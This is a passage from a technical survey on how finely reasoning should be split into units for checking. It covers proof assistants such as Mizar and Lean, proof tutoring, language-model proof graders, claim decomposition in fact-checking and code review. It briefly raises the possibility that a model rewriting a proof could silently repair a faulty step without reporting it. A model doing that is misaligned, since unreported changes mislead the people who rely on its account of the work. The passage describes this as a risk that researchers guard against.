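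High agreement is just as easy to misread. Krippendorff gives the example of dividing a radio talk show into 30-second intervals, which are easy to count and seem objective but can separate a question from its answer. Similarly, nearly everyone would find the same three sentences in the speed-limit argument, but a checker that tested them separately would miss the causal leap.

That error is in the link between the units, so readers also need to agree on which units support which. In the essays, kappa for support links was 0.71. In the German reviews, annotators agreed on 94 percent of the possible pairs of units, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.49, because about 92 percent of the pairs had no link. Stab and Gurevych found that annotators agreed less about what a premise supports when a paragraph contained several claims or a chain of premises. A reader could also most easily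 overlook a bad inference in those paragraphs.

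## How much may one step leave out? Lessons from proof checking

Two annotators can agree on where each step in a text begins and ends and still disagree about whether a step skips too much. The boundaries determine what each step contains, but not how much reasoning a reader must supply to reach it from the earlier steps. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied these gaps most precisely, because in a proof they can count the inferences that a step leaves out.

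In a fully formal proof, every line applies one rule from a fixed list, so a simple program can check the proof and the reader never has to fill a gap. In a published proof, one line may stand for a page of work that the author expects an expert to reconstruct.

### One step at three sizes

*Granularity-Adaptive Proof Presentation* (Schiller and Benzmüller, 2009) examines a short textbook proof that $A \cap (B \cup C)$ and $(A \cap B) \cup (A \cap C)$ are the same set, where $\cap$ means "in both sets" and $\cup$ means "in at least one of them". Halfway through, the proof goes in one step from "$y$ is in $A \cap B$ or in $A \cap C$" to "$y \in A$, and either $y \in B$ or $y \in C$".

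The proof assistant Ωmega needs three inferences to get there, each of which applies one definition or known fact:

1. ($y \in A$ and $y \in B$) or $y \in A \cap C$, by the definition of intersection
2. ($y \in A$ and $y \in B$) or ($y \in A$ and $y \in C$), by the same definition
3. $y \in A$ and ($y \in B$ or $y \in C$), because "and" distributes over "or"

Line 3 can be divided further. Natural deduction, a standard set of basic logical rules, has no rule for distribution, so the proof must treat two cases. If $y$ is in $A$ and $B$, one rule gives $y \in A$, and the same rule gives $y \in B$. A second rule weakens $y \in B$ to "$y \in B$ or $y \in C$", and a third joins this to $y \in A$. The other case also takes four applications, and one more combines the cases, so a line that few readers would pause over takes nine applications in total.

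The textbook takes smaller steps in the first half of the proof, where it needs the same facts in the opposite direction. It applies distribution in one step and the definition of intersection in another. By the second half, the reader has seen both moves, and the textbook combines them into one step. How much a step can leave out therefore depends partly on what earlier steps have shown.

### What a checker counts as obvious

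A proof assistant needs a rule for how much a step may leave out, and the usual rule is to accept a step if a fixed program can fill in the missing reasoning. Mizar, in development since the 1970s, works this way. The user writes a statement, then the word "by" and the earlier statements that support it. If Mizar's checker can derive the new statement from those, it accepts the step. If not, it reports "This inference is not accepted", and the user has to cite more support or add steps in between. *Mizar in a Nutshell* (Grabowski, Korniłowicz and Naumowicz, 2010) describes the checker as having its own concept of obviousness.

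The strength of the checker is a design choice. Giero and Wiedijk place Mizar in the middle of a range of automation. At one end, Automath and Agda have none, so the user must write out every inference. At the other, ACL2 and Theorema try to prove each lemma from the previous ones without help. According to TPTP's *Mizar Proof Structure*, the inferences that Mizar accepts should be neither too strong nor too simple for people to understand.

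The logician Martin Davis proposed an exact definition of an obvious inference in 1981. Suppose the premises $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_k$ are general statements, true of every object. Roughly, a conclusion $C$ follows obviously if it takes no more than one instance of each premise to derive it:

$$\varphi_1(t_1), \dots, \varphi_k(t_k) \vdash C$$

Here $t_i$ is the object, or objects, to which one applies premise $i$, and $\vdash$ means that $C$ follows using only the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". For example, one premise might be that if $X$ is a subset of $Y$ and $Y$ is a subset of $Z$, then $X$ is a subset of $Z$. If $A$ is a subset of $B$ and $B$ is a subset of $D$, one use of this premise shows that $A$ is a subset of $D$, so the inference is obvious by Davis's definition. If $D$ is also a subset of $E$, showing that $A$ is a subset of $E$ takes two uses. This second inference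 is not obvious by the definition, so the writer has to state the intermediate result, even though most readers would find both inferences easy.

Mizar's developers had an exact definition of an acceptable step but still disagreed about what the checker should accept. In a mailing-list exchange, Piotr Rudnicki wanted it to accept a certain fact about functions on the natural numbers without further help. He thought that only one substitution was possible and cited Davis. Andrzej Trybulec, who created Mizar, replied in *Unique substitution* that other substitutions were possible and that Davis required only that a suitable one exist, "and the obvious problem is how to find it". He also didn't want special rules that might help once in a thousand inferences. Besides defining an acceptable step, someone therefore has to decide how hard the checker should search.

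What counts as obvious depends on the checker. *Computer aided reasoning*, an early paper on Mizar, compares two proofs of the same proposition. Both use the same idea, but they are written for different checkers, the stronger of which uses Davis's notion of obviousness. More recently, Naumowicz connected Mizar to a SAT solver, a program that settles questions of pure "and/or/not" logic. The aim was for the checker to accept a library theorem about unions and intersections as obvious, so that its proof could be deleted.

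A step that a proof checker doesn't need may still matter to people. Mizar comes with a tool that marks such steps. In the manual's example, a proof states that $a = b$, $b = c$ and $c = d$, then derives $a = c$ and then $a = d$. The tool flags $a = c$, since the checker can get from the three equations to $a = d$ directly. Grabowski and colleagues call this tool controversial because it sometimes flags steps that are crucial for understanding the idea of the proof.

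Isabelle, another proof assistant, has a structured language called Isar. Freek Wiedijk finds in *The Mathematical Vernacular* that Mizar and Isar have essentially the same proof language, in which natural deduction provides the structure and automated inference connects the steps. Isabelle also sends every inference through a small core program, so an automated method that fills a large gap has to produce inferences the core can check. A large step is therefore as safe as a small one, and its size matters mainly to the people who read and maintain the proof.

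Essays and ordinary mathematical prose have no such core. A checker that reads a large step has to fill in the missing reasoning and judge the result itself, so step size affects both how easy the work is to follow and how reliable the verdict is.

### Sketches and levels of detail

Writers can also leave gaps on purpose and fill them later. In a formal proof sketch, which Wiedijk developed in *Formal proof sketches* (2004), the writer states the main steps in a proof assistant's language but omits many of the steps and references between them. The proof assistant can confirm that the sketch's structure is sound, and the only errors it reports are missing justifications.

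A proof that there are infinitely many primes shows what a sketch can omit. The usual argument takes a prime that divides $k = n! + 1$, and such a prime exists only if $k$ is at least 2. The full Mizar version in *Ten Formal Proof Sketches* establishes this in three steps, none of which many textbooks would mention: $n!$ is greater than 0, so it is at least 1, so $k$ is at least 2.

The de Bruijn factor measures how much such details lengthen a proof overall. It is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal text it formalizes, and is named after N. G. de Bruijn, who designed Automath. Wiedijk estimated it at about four for several proofs. The factor is an average over a whole text, so it doesn't show where the gaps are, and a proof with a low factor could still contain one line that takes a month to justify.

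Another approach is to write the proof at several levels of detail. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, proposed in the 1990s that every step should either be obvious or have its own proof in smaller numbered steps underneath. In the set-theory example, the top level would contain three steps: the left-hand set is a subset of the right-hand set, the right is a subset of the left, and so the two are equal. Readers can read the proof of any step they doubt and skip the others. Lamport advised authors to divide steps until the smallest are obvious, and then to go one level further.

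Such a proof has no single level of detail, and the reader chooses one while reading. As with a hierarchical plan, the same tree can be divided into steps in many ways. The author still has to write the lowest level, and a reader who never opens it will miss any errors there.

#### Proofs written by AI

Sketches suit language models because a model can write the main steps and leave the rest to a prover. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), a model drafted an informal proof and turned it into a formal sketch with the same structure, and an automated prover tried to fill each gap. This method solved 39.3 percent of competition problems, compared with 20.9 percent for the prover alone. A sketch succeeded only if the prover could fill every gap, so the prover's ability limited how much each step could leave out.

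The same division of labour can start from a proof written in near-ordinary English. De Lon (2025), in *Natural language understanding in natural proof checking*, presents a proof of Cantor's theorem, that no function from a set $A$ reaches every subset of $A$. The proof assumes that some function $f$ does, and one line states without giving a reason that $f(a') = B$ for some element $a'$. The software turns each such gap into a task for a prover, which here has to find that $B$ is a subset of $A$ and use the assumption that $f$ reaches every subset.

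AI systems now write complete proofs of research-level results in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. Lean users often bridge gaps with tactics, which are commands that search for the missing inferences. The whole set-theory proof can look like this:

```
example {α : Type*} (A B C : Set α) :
    A ∩ (B ∪ C) = (A ∩ B) ∪ (A ∩ C) := by
  ext x
  simp only [Set.mem_inter_iff, Set.mem_union]
  tauto
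```

The command `ext x` replaces the equation with the claim that any $x$ is in one set exactly when it is in the other. The next line replaces $\cap$ and $\cup$ with "and" and "or", and `tauto` proves the remaining logic. These three commands cover the textbook's dozen steps. The proof is certain, but a student who reads it learns little about why the sets are equal. The steps that make a proof easy to check can therefore differ from the steps that make it easy to understand.

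### What a formal check leaves open

A proof assistant confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Wiedijk (2012) considers a mismatch between statement and intention the one serious risk that remains with the best systems. When this happens, the mathematics is free of errors but is the "wrong" mathematics.

Such mistakes are easy to make. In Lean's standard library, any number divided by zero equals zero, a convention that saves users from handling zero as a special case. Suppose someone proves in Lean that a function always returns the total of a list divided by its length. The theorem would cover the empty list, whose average would be 0. The Python function `average` discussed earlier crashes on that list, so anyone who relied on the theorem would be wrong about the real program.

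Making the proof's steps smaller doesn't reduce this risk, because the error would be in the formal statement or its definitions. Someone has to compare these with the original question. In the speed-limit argument, for example, a model asked to formalize "the new limit saved ten lives" might write $50 - 40 = 10$. Lean would accept the proof, but the statement leaves out what caused the fall in deaths.

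### Judging step size in tutoring

A tutor can't use a single standard of obviousness, since a step that is fine for a graduate may be too large for a beginner. *Towards an Intelligent Tutor for Mathematical Proofs* (Autexier, Dietrich and Schiller, 2012) describes a project that studied this to build tutoring software. Thirty-seven students wrote proofs about mathematical relations in a chat program, while experienced human tutors played the part of the software. The tutors gave each step separate ratings for correctness, size and relevance.

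In one exchange, a student wrote a true formula but skipped the step that led to it. The tutor marked it correct and relevant but "too coarse-grained", and asked what it followed from. The student gave the reason, and the tutor accepted the step as appropriate. Many step-wise checkers give each step only one label, so they must either accept a correct step with a gap or mark it wrong. With a separate label for step size, they could prompt for the missing part instead.

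The tutoring software tries to connect each student step to the earlier ones using at most four of Ωmega's inferences. In a test on 144 student steps, it accepted 113 of the 116 that tutors had judged correct and rejected all 28 incorrect ones. The limit keeps the search finite. Autexier and colleagues also had a teaching reason to look at what the software filled in, because if a powerful prover may fill any gap, a student can state the theorem as the first step and leave the proof to the software.

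#### Too small, appropriate or too big

Schiller and Benzmüller treat step size as a classification problem. A program describes each step by about twenty general features, plus others for particular definitions and theories. They include:

- how many inferences the step contains
- how many different concepts it uses, and how many of those the student has yet to master
- whether it introduces a new assumption
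- whether all its inferences work on the same part of a formula
- whether the text names the definitions it relies on

A set of rules then labels the step too small, appropriate or too big. To present a proof, the program adds inferences to a step until the rules label it appropriate, then displays the result. If the step becomes too big, the program goes back one inference. Using rules that the researchers had fitted to the textbook's proof, it turned Ωmega's fifteen inferences into a twelve-step proof that closely resembles the textbook's. This shows that the features can describe the textbook author's choices, but not that they predict what other authors would do.

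In a better test, a mathematician with tutoring experience judged 135 steps of one, two or three inferences each. Rules learned from some of these judgements predicted the others correctly 84.6 percent of the time. Another learning method reached 86.7 percent after the researchers removed the features for particular definitions. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62 for the rules and 0.68 for the other method.

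Under one of the learned rules, a step of one or two inferences is too small if it applies a definition once where it could have applied it twice and the student already knows every concept involved. In the set-theory example, line 1 of the three-line version unpacks $A \cap B$ but leaves $A \cap C$ for the next line, so it is too small for a student who knows these concepts. The rule would not apply to a student still learning what intersection means, and line 1 might then be the right size.

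These rules came from one person's judgements. In a separate experiment, four expert tutors judged steps that mostly contained one or a few inferences. They considered single-inference steps appropriate in 93, 69, 83 and 96 percent of cases. Agreement was only moderate once the researchers allowed for how often everyone chose "appropriate". When at least three tutors agreed, the number of inferences best predicted their verdict. Counting inferences therefore gives a reasonable first estimate of step size, but the tutors applied different standards, since one rejected nearly a third of single-inference steps and another rejected 4 percent.

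### Grading natural-language proofs

Most AI-written proofs are still in ordinary mathematical prose, where no program sets the standard for what counts as obvious. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), expert annotators spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to competition problems, written by three leading models of the time. A step earned credit only if it was correct and had enough support. A step that said "X follows from Y" earned credit only if the solution had justified Y and used it properly. The annotators kept grading after the first error and marked any step that built on an earlier mistake as wrong. They labelled 58 percent of the steps correct.

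The models tested as checkers often accepted steps that left out too much. In one solution, a model showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. A human annotator rejected the step, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted it. In another solution, the writer divided the problem into cases but handled only some of them, and the same checker accepted that too.

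Weaker checkers accepted almost every step. Judging by its scores, Llama-3.3-70B approved about 98 percent of the correct steps but caught only about 10 percent of the incorrect ones. GPT-5, the best checker in the study, averaged 86.5 percent over the two kinds of step. All these models are now old, but the weak ones differ from Mizar in how they handle a gap that is too large for them to check. Mizar rejects the step even if the conclusion is true, while a weak language model tends to accept it even if the conclusion is false.

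The benchmark doesn't test how checkers handle very large steps. Pandit and colleagues asked the models to write exam-style proofs in steps, then removed solutions that consisted of a few long, dense steps. That made the annotation practical, but it also removed the cases where it would have been hardest to decide what a step may omit.

#### Rewriting a proof before checking it

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, don't accept the steps they receive. Their method has a language model rewrite the proof as modules, still in ordinary mathematical language. Each module $v_i$ consists of premises $P_i$, a conclusion $c_i$ and a proof $\pi_i$. Modules can also inherit premises from a larger section, as when a paper states once that $S$ is a vector space and then relies on this for several pages. The premises available to a module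 are therefore

$$P_i \cup \bigcup_{v_j \in \text{Anc}(v_i)} P_j$$

where $\text{Anc}(v_i)$ is the set of modules that contain it.

The checker reads one module at a time, along with the premises and conclusions of any other modules that module cites. It assumes those conclusions are correct and checks whether the module uses them properly. A final model then decides which of the reported problems are serious, because a missing case should count for more than a typo. The user can tell this model how strict to be, and so choose how much a step may leave out.

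One example comes from a solution to a 2024 olympiad problem. An early result shows that a set $S$ can't contain both a number $d$ and its negative. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in $S$ have the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the early result but not the stronger claim. Many lines separate the result from its misuse in the original solution, but the rewritten module puts them side by side, and the checker finds the error.

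On *Hard2Verify*, this method found roughly 90 percent of the wrong steps over eight runs, about as many as the same model found when given the whole solution, and raised 28 percent fewer false alarms. Barkallah and colleagues also tried grading the original steps one at a time, either alone or with the full solution as context. Neither version did as well as the full method, so the steps into which the solution-writing models had divided their proofs were not the best units for checking them.

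Research papers are harder to check. The team collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected errors, 109 in all. Papers have no agreed steps, so the benchmark records each error by location, such as "Lemma 4.1". Both methods missed about 40 percent of the errors, even after eight runs. For a smaller collection, mathematicians had refereed AI-written proofs of research problems and explained the errors. With a stronger model, one run of the module method found 66 percent of the 24 errors, compared with 54 percent for whole-proof checking, a difference of about three errors. The rate of false alarms was about the same.

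The rewritten proof may also not match the original, a risk Lean users will recognise. A model could repair a faulty step without reporting it. The researchers therefore have a model compare the two versions and correct any differences. For the refereed proofs, they also check that the rewritten theorem is the one the problem asked for.

### Essays and plans

Barkallah and colleagues expect explicit premises and conclusions to help in other fields, such as the empirical sciences, but they tested only mathematics. Some lessons from proof checking should apply outside mathematics. An author can list the earlier statements each step relies on, as Mizar users do after "by". A developer can decide which reader the steps are for, since a traffic engineer needs less explanation than a city councillor. A long report or plan can have levels, so an overseer sees "find a venue" first and opens the individual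 actions only where something looks wrong.

Counting inferences is less useful outside mathematics. When a sound proof skips a step, the missing part follows from definitions and results that its readers already accept, so the number of missing inferences is a fair measure of the gap. An essay more often leaves out a factual premise, such as the speed-limit argument's unstated assumption that nothing else affected road deaths. That gap is tiny when measured in inferences, but readers can't fill it by reasoning from the rest of the passage.

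The conclusions of essays and plans can also fail later. In ordinary logic, adding information never invalidates a proof:

$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash C, \text{ then } \Gamma \cup \{N\} \vdash C$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the set of premises and $N$ is any new statement. A checker therefore never has to recheck a step it has approved. An argument about causes lacks this guarantee. Suppose the city had compared itself with similar towns and reasonably concluded that the new limit had saved lives. If new records showed that its traffic had fallen by 20 percent while traffic elsewhere had not, deaths per kilometre driven would be unchanged, and the conclusion would lose most of its support. Plans have the same weakness, since booking a room is a valid action only until another group takes it.

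A checker could handle some of these changes by recording which steps depend on which statements. If the room becomes unavailable, it can recheck only the actions that need the room. The traffic figures are harder because they don't contradict anything in the argument. The city still cut its limit, and deaths still fell from 50 to 40. A checker that returned to a step only when one of its listed premises changed would never recheck the causal claim.

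## Do smaller units catch more errors?

Smaller units should help a checker catch errors, because each one contains less to overlook. But a checker that judges fifty units instead of one also has fifty chances to make a mistake.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 2 percent of correct steps, and one rejected step is enough to reject the whole output. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it rejects an output with $n$ correct steps is

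$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

If a checker wrongly rejects 2 percent of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one step in 18 percent of correct 10-step outputs and 64 percent of correct 50-step outputs. If the same output is split into 50 steps instead of 10, keeping the figure at 18 percent means the checker can wrongly reject only about 0.4 percent of steps, a fifth of the original rate. Real mistakes are not fully independent, since a checker that misunderstands a term may reject every step that uses it. Clustered mistakes affect fewer outputs, but the risk still rises with the number of steps.

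Smaller steps can be worth using despite this drawback if they reveal enough extra errors. Imagine 1,000 outputs of ten steps each, of which 100 contain one error. One checker reads each output as a whole, finds half of the errors and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the good outputs. Another judges each step, finds 80 percent of the errors and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the correct steps. The first rejects 50 faulty outputs and 18 good ones, while the second rejects 83 and 165. The extra rejections are justified if a missed error could kill someone, but not if each rejection takes up an hour of an expert's time.

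In about three of those 83 rejections, the checker missed the real error and rejected a correct step instead. These lucky rejections are more common in longer outputs. With 50 steps, a checker that never detected the error would still reject 63 percent of the faulty outputs. Counting only rejected faulty outputs would treat these as successes, so a test must also measure how many good outputs the checker rejects, or whether the checker found the right step.

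Designers can also change how they combine the verdicts. Rejecting an output only when most of its steps fail would almost eliminate false alarms, but it would hide a single fatal mistake, as averaging the scores would.

### Whole claims or parts of claims

Fact-checking offers the most direct tests of unit size, because researchers can give a model the same claim whole or in parts. The argument for splitting a claim is that most of it can be true while one part is false. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of a summary stating that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, and that experts disagree. This sentence contains four atomic claims, one for each side's view of each problem. In the source, the expert disagrees about labor but accepts the airlines' point about weather, so one of the four is wrong. A checker that reads the sentence as a whole can easily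 miss the error.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in an error analysis that when a model did not split a statement with several parts, the checker tended to accept the whole statement on evidence for only some of the parts.

But splitting claims did not reliably help in the tests that *MiniCheck* reports. The tests ran eight checkers on ten datasets, and a split claim passed only if all its parts did. GPT-4's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones, rose from 75.3 to 75.6 percent. Changes for the seven smaller checkers ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2, and the paper's own best model, one of the seven, fell from 74.7 to 73.3 percent. Most claims had two to four parts, which multiplied the cost by about the same number. For GPT-4, the cost of the whole test rose from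 \$107 to \$212.

These models are old, but the paper's alternative is still relevant. It trained small checkers on claims that a document no longer supported once a single fact was removed from the document. That way, the checkers could learn to consider every part of a claim without being given a list of the parts. The paper also notes that splitting a claim may still be necessary for finding evidence, even if it isn't for judging the claim.

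#### Parts that are each supported but not true together

Splitting a claim can do serious harm if the parts don't suit it. Dey and Collomosse divided claims by who, what, when, where, why and how, and had a model look for evidence for each part that applied. They then added a second check, where the model looked for a passage that supported or contradicted the full claim and used it to revise the verdict. They also tried replacing the fixed questions with atomic claims. The table gives the accuracy of two models in percent. FEVER consists of short claims about facts in Wikipedia, SciFact of scientific claims, and the other two datasets of claims that may need evidence from several documents.

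| Model and dataset | Whole claim | Fixed questions | Fixed questions, then full claim | Atomic claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, FEVER | 88.7 | 61.1 | 78.7 | 93.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, SciFact | 76.1 | 68.6 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, 5PILS | 74.8 | 66.2 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
| Gemma2-9B, DP | 61.9 | 66.3 | 67.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, FEVER | 88.2 | 64.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, SciFact | 69.7 | 71.3 | 75.5 | 72.3 |
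| Qwen3-4B, 5PILS | 71.8 | 71.1 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, DP | 57.9 | 41.5 | 52.2 | 57.4 |

The largest loss was 27.6 points, for Gemma on FEVER. Many FEVER claims are already close to a single fact, and separating the "who" from the "what" leaves fragments too vague to check. A third model, Llama3.1-8B, also did worse with the fixed questions on all four datasets. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where the questions lowered accuracy, checking the full claim afterwards recovered 53.2 percent of the loss. By the paper's figures, the recovery was about 77 percent for Qwen and 66 percent for Gemma, but only 21 percent for Llama.

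Dey and Collomosse also classified the ways a "supported" verdict can rest on bad evidence. The examples below use the claim that the city cut its speed limit in 2022.

| Failure | Evidence that seems to support the claim |
|---|---|
| Wrong identity | A different city cut its limit in 2022. |
| Wrong property, action, quantity or time | The city proposed a cut in 2022. |
| Parts supported separately but not together | The city cut its limit in 2019, and it cut bus fares in 2022. |
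| Defeated by context | The city cut its limit in 2022, but a court blocked the change before it took effect. |
| Impossible to judge | The quotation is empty, garbled or missing from the source. |

Splitting a claim encourages the third failure, in which every part has support but the whole claim is false. The claim that the city cut its speed limit in 2022 can be false even if one document confirms that it cut its speed limit and another that it made a cut in 2022. Judging the parts better would not reveal the error, because every verdict on a part is already correct. Dey and Collomosse added a final filter that compares the full claim with short passages from the evidence, and it mainly reduced errors of this kind. It could not fix most cases of wrong identity or wrong action, because the model had never extracted the right passage.

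Splitting also affects how often the quoted evidence establishes the claim, which accuracy doesn't measure. When Llama judged whole claims from DP, 67.4 percent of its verdicts were right, but the evidence it quoted established the claim in only 29.7 percent of the cases it called supported. With the fixed questions, accuracy fell to 51.4 percent, while the share of supported verdicts with adequate evidence rose to 72.5 percent. Someone who has to audit the verdicts might prefer the second system. However, a checker can also raise that share by calling fewer claims supported, so the researchers advise reporting both numbers.

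Atomic claims mostly did less harm than fixed questions, because the number of parts can vary with the claim. A short FEVER claim may stay whole, while a 5PILS claim typically becomes about three parts. On FEVER, Gemma's accuracy was 32 points higher with atomic claims than with fixed questions, a much larger difference than between atomic claims and whole claims. The method of splitting can therefore matter more than whether the claim is split. Compared with whole claims, atomic claims raised accuracy in four of the eight rows and lowered it in the other four.

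#### Evidence for each part

A checker given a small claim and a lot of evidence still has to find the relevant passage. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news and divided into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators judged each sub-claim and marked the sentences that justified their verdict. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the original claims with different kinds of help. Its performance was scored by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives true and false claims equal weight.

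| What the model received | Verdicts on the sub-claims | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim with all its evidence | None | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims, with all the evidence repeated for each | Correct | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence | Correct | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims, with all the evidence repeated for each | None | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence | None | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims, with all the evidence repeated for each | The model's own | 0.434 |
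| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence | The model's own | 0.596 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting a claim helps only when each sub-claim has its own evidence and a reliable verdict. The model with the best score had both, but it was given the correct verdict for each sub-claim. With matched evidence but without those verdicts, the score was slightly lower than when the claim was left whole.

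The last two rows are closer to ordinary use because the model judged the sub-claims itself. When it also had to use all the evidence at once, it scored far lower than it did on whole claims. The 0.596 in the last row is better than 0.564, but it varied considerably between runs, and people had selected the evidence. On two other collections of claims, which had neither matched evidence nor verdicts, splitting lowered the score from 0.737 to 0.725 and from 0.755 to 0.688.

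False alarms are also harder to avoid with small units. In this data, about 20 percent of the whole claims were false but only 8 percent of the sub-claims, since one false part can make a whole claim false. As errors become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms, even if the checker's error rates stay the same. The paper's figures on how well Qwen judged sub-claims are not fully consistent, but they suggest that it found about three in ten of the false ones and that most of the sub-claims it called false were not false.

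A second model was worse at judging sub-claims, but when each sub-claim had its own evidence, its verdicts led to nearly the same score on whole claims (0.584). It often answered "unverified", which Akhter and colleagues argue does less damage than a confident mistake. That is sensible advice for limiting false alarms, but it doesn't help catch errors, because this model found only 4 percent of the false sub-claims.

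#### Fitting the claim to the checker

The best size may also depend on who is checking. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measured the size of a claim as

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of facts})$$

so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and a claim with four has atomicity 2. They built larger claims by repeatedly joining pairs of smaller ones, then recorded each checker's confidence, the difference between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". Among checkers that could look up evidence, a version of Llama 3 was most confident about single facts, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims with four. Splitting everything into single facts would therefore suit the first checker but not the second.

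Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to decide whether to split each claim further, with the change in the checker's confidence as the reward. For claims with two or four facts, the model raised the checker's confidence by an average of 0.07 compared with four fixed methods of splitting. It also raised accuracy by an average of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the claims came from the search service PerplexityAI.

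For claims from ChatGPT, confidence also rose, but the researchers report almost no gain in accuracy. Their detailed results look worse, since accuracy on ChatGPT claims with four facts averaged about 0.83 with the fixed methods and 0.64 with the trained one. They attribute this to the claims being too difficult for the checker.

The rule for combining verdicts may explain more. A claim counted as true only if the checker accepted every part, so one false alarm was enough to reject it. For the four-fact ChatGPT claims, six of the twelve combinations of fixed method and checker have the same accuracy, 0.835. For the PerplexityAI claims, five of the twelve have an accuracy of 0.392. The most likely reason is that the checker rejected every claim in these cases. That would give an accuracy of 0.835 if 83.5 percent of the ChatGPT claims were false. A method that accepted more claims would then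 gain accuracy on the PerplexityAI claims, most of which would be true, and lose accuracy on the ChatGPT claims. If so, the trained method mainly reduced false alarms and did not make the checker better at finding errors.

Some claims may not need splitting. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham et al., 2025) sorts claims by whether a model can verify them correctly without breaking them into sub-questions, then predicts a new claim's group from the model's internal activity. The paper uses this prediction to decide which claims get several attempts at reasoning, but a system could also use it to decide which claims to split.

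#### A large gain from splitting

*CREDENCE* reports the most favourable results for splitting. Its method repairs atomic claims that lack a name or contain more than one assertion. The paper compares this method with checking whole claims and with using the prompt from FActScore, an earlier method that lists atomic facts. The same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model checked the claims each time. The table shows accuracy in percent.

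| Dataset | Whole claim | *CREDENCE* | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
| PubHealth | 68.8 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1 | 67.0 | 58.3 |
| SciFact | 54.1 | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| CovidFact | 69.1 | 71.2 | 49.4 |

An example from SciFact shows how splitting can help. One claim is that a gene variant, expressed in neurons grown from stem cells, increases two harmful processes and causes a type of neuron to degenerate. A second claim, which is true, is identical except that the variant delays the degeneration. When the model judged each claim whole, it accepted both, because the evidence strongly supported everything they had in common. When it judged the degeneration part separately, it accepted "delays" and rejected "causes".

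This explanation depends on how the system combines its verdicts, and the paper describes the rule in two incompatible ways. In one passage, the system gives a claim the verdict that most of its parts received. The false claim would then still pass, since two of its three parts are true. In another passage, the system rejects a claim if any part fails, which produces the correct result in the example.

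The second rule also makes rejection more likely, and about two-thirds of the SciFact claims were false. A checker that rejected every claim would have scored about 66 percent, compared with 54.1 percent for whole claims. Part of the 26-point gain may therefore come from rejecting more claims overall. Only 12 percent of the SciFact claims joined separate assertions with a word such as "and", which is another reason to doubt that separating assertions explains the whole gain. In Dey and Collomosse's tests on SciFact, atomic claims raised one model's accuracy by 2.6 points and lowered the other's by 2.2.

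The comparison with FActScore supports the narrower conclusion that splitting text into badly chosen parts can be worse than not splitting it. On CovidFact, the FActScore prompt lowered accuracy by almost 20 points. In examples from other collections, it dropped the number from "1,000 years" and changed a report of what people said they thought into a plain statement of what they believed. *CREDENCE* also loses information, since its prompt splits sentences at "because" and "so" without keeping the inference that these words mark.

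#### True parts and a misleading whole

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence on splitting as mixed. It found no criterion in the literature guaranteeing that splitting a claim into atomic ones preserves its truth.

The survey also points out that a claim can be true and still mislead, because readers infer more than it states. If the speed-limit argument gave only the new limit and the fall in deaths, both true, many readers would still conclude that the limit had saved ten lives. To notice the problem, a checker has to consider the two statements together and think about why the author put them side by side.

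Arithmetic errors are easier to catch. VeriFin, a system cited in the survey, compares financial claims with company filings and uses a logic program to check them. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. It did better because it checked the numbers exactly, and no choice of unit size can replace that check.

### One code change or two

Programmers face a similar choice when they send code for review. A programmer who has fixed one feature and added another can submit both changes together or separately. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) reports a controlled experiment on this choice with 28 developers, 12 professionals and 16 students.

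The developers reviewed two changes to a Java version of a popular arcade game. One gave an enemy character a new way of choosing its moves, and the other reorganised code that all the enemies shared. The changes covered about 100 lines in seven files, and the researchers had hidden three defects in them. Half of the developers received both changes in one submission, and the other half received them as two separate submissions. In the table, $p$ is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect.

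| Result | One submission | Two submissions | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s | 0.66 |

Splitting didn't help the reviewers find more defects. They found slightly fewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The clearest result is that false alarms fell, when they would be expected to rise if mistakes were independent.

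Screen recordings suggest a reason. Developers who received two submissions more often opened related files to see how the rest of the program used the code. In the other group, one reviewer raised a false alarm after wrongly thinking that only one class used a certain method. The smaller submissions narrowed what the reviewers had to judge without restricting what they could read. Many of the fact-checking experiments restricted both, because a checker that received a sub-claim no longer saw the rest of the claim. A language model that reviews code will benefit in the same way only if it can and does open the other files.

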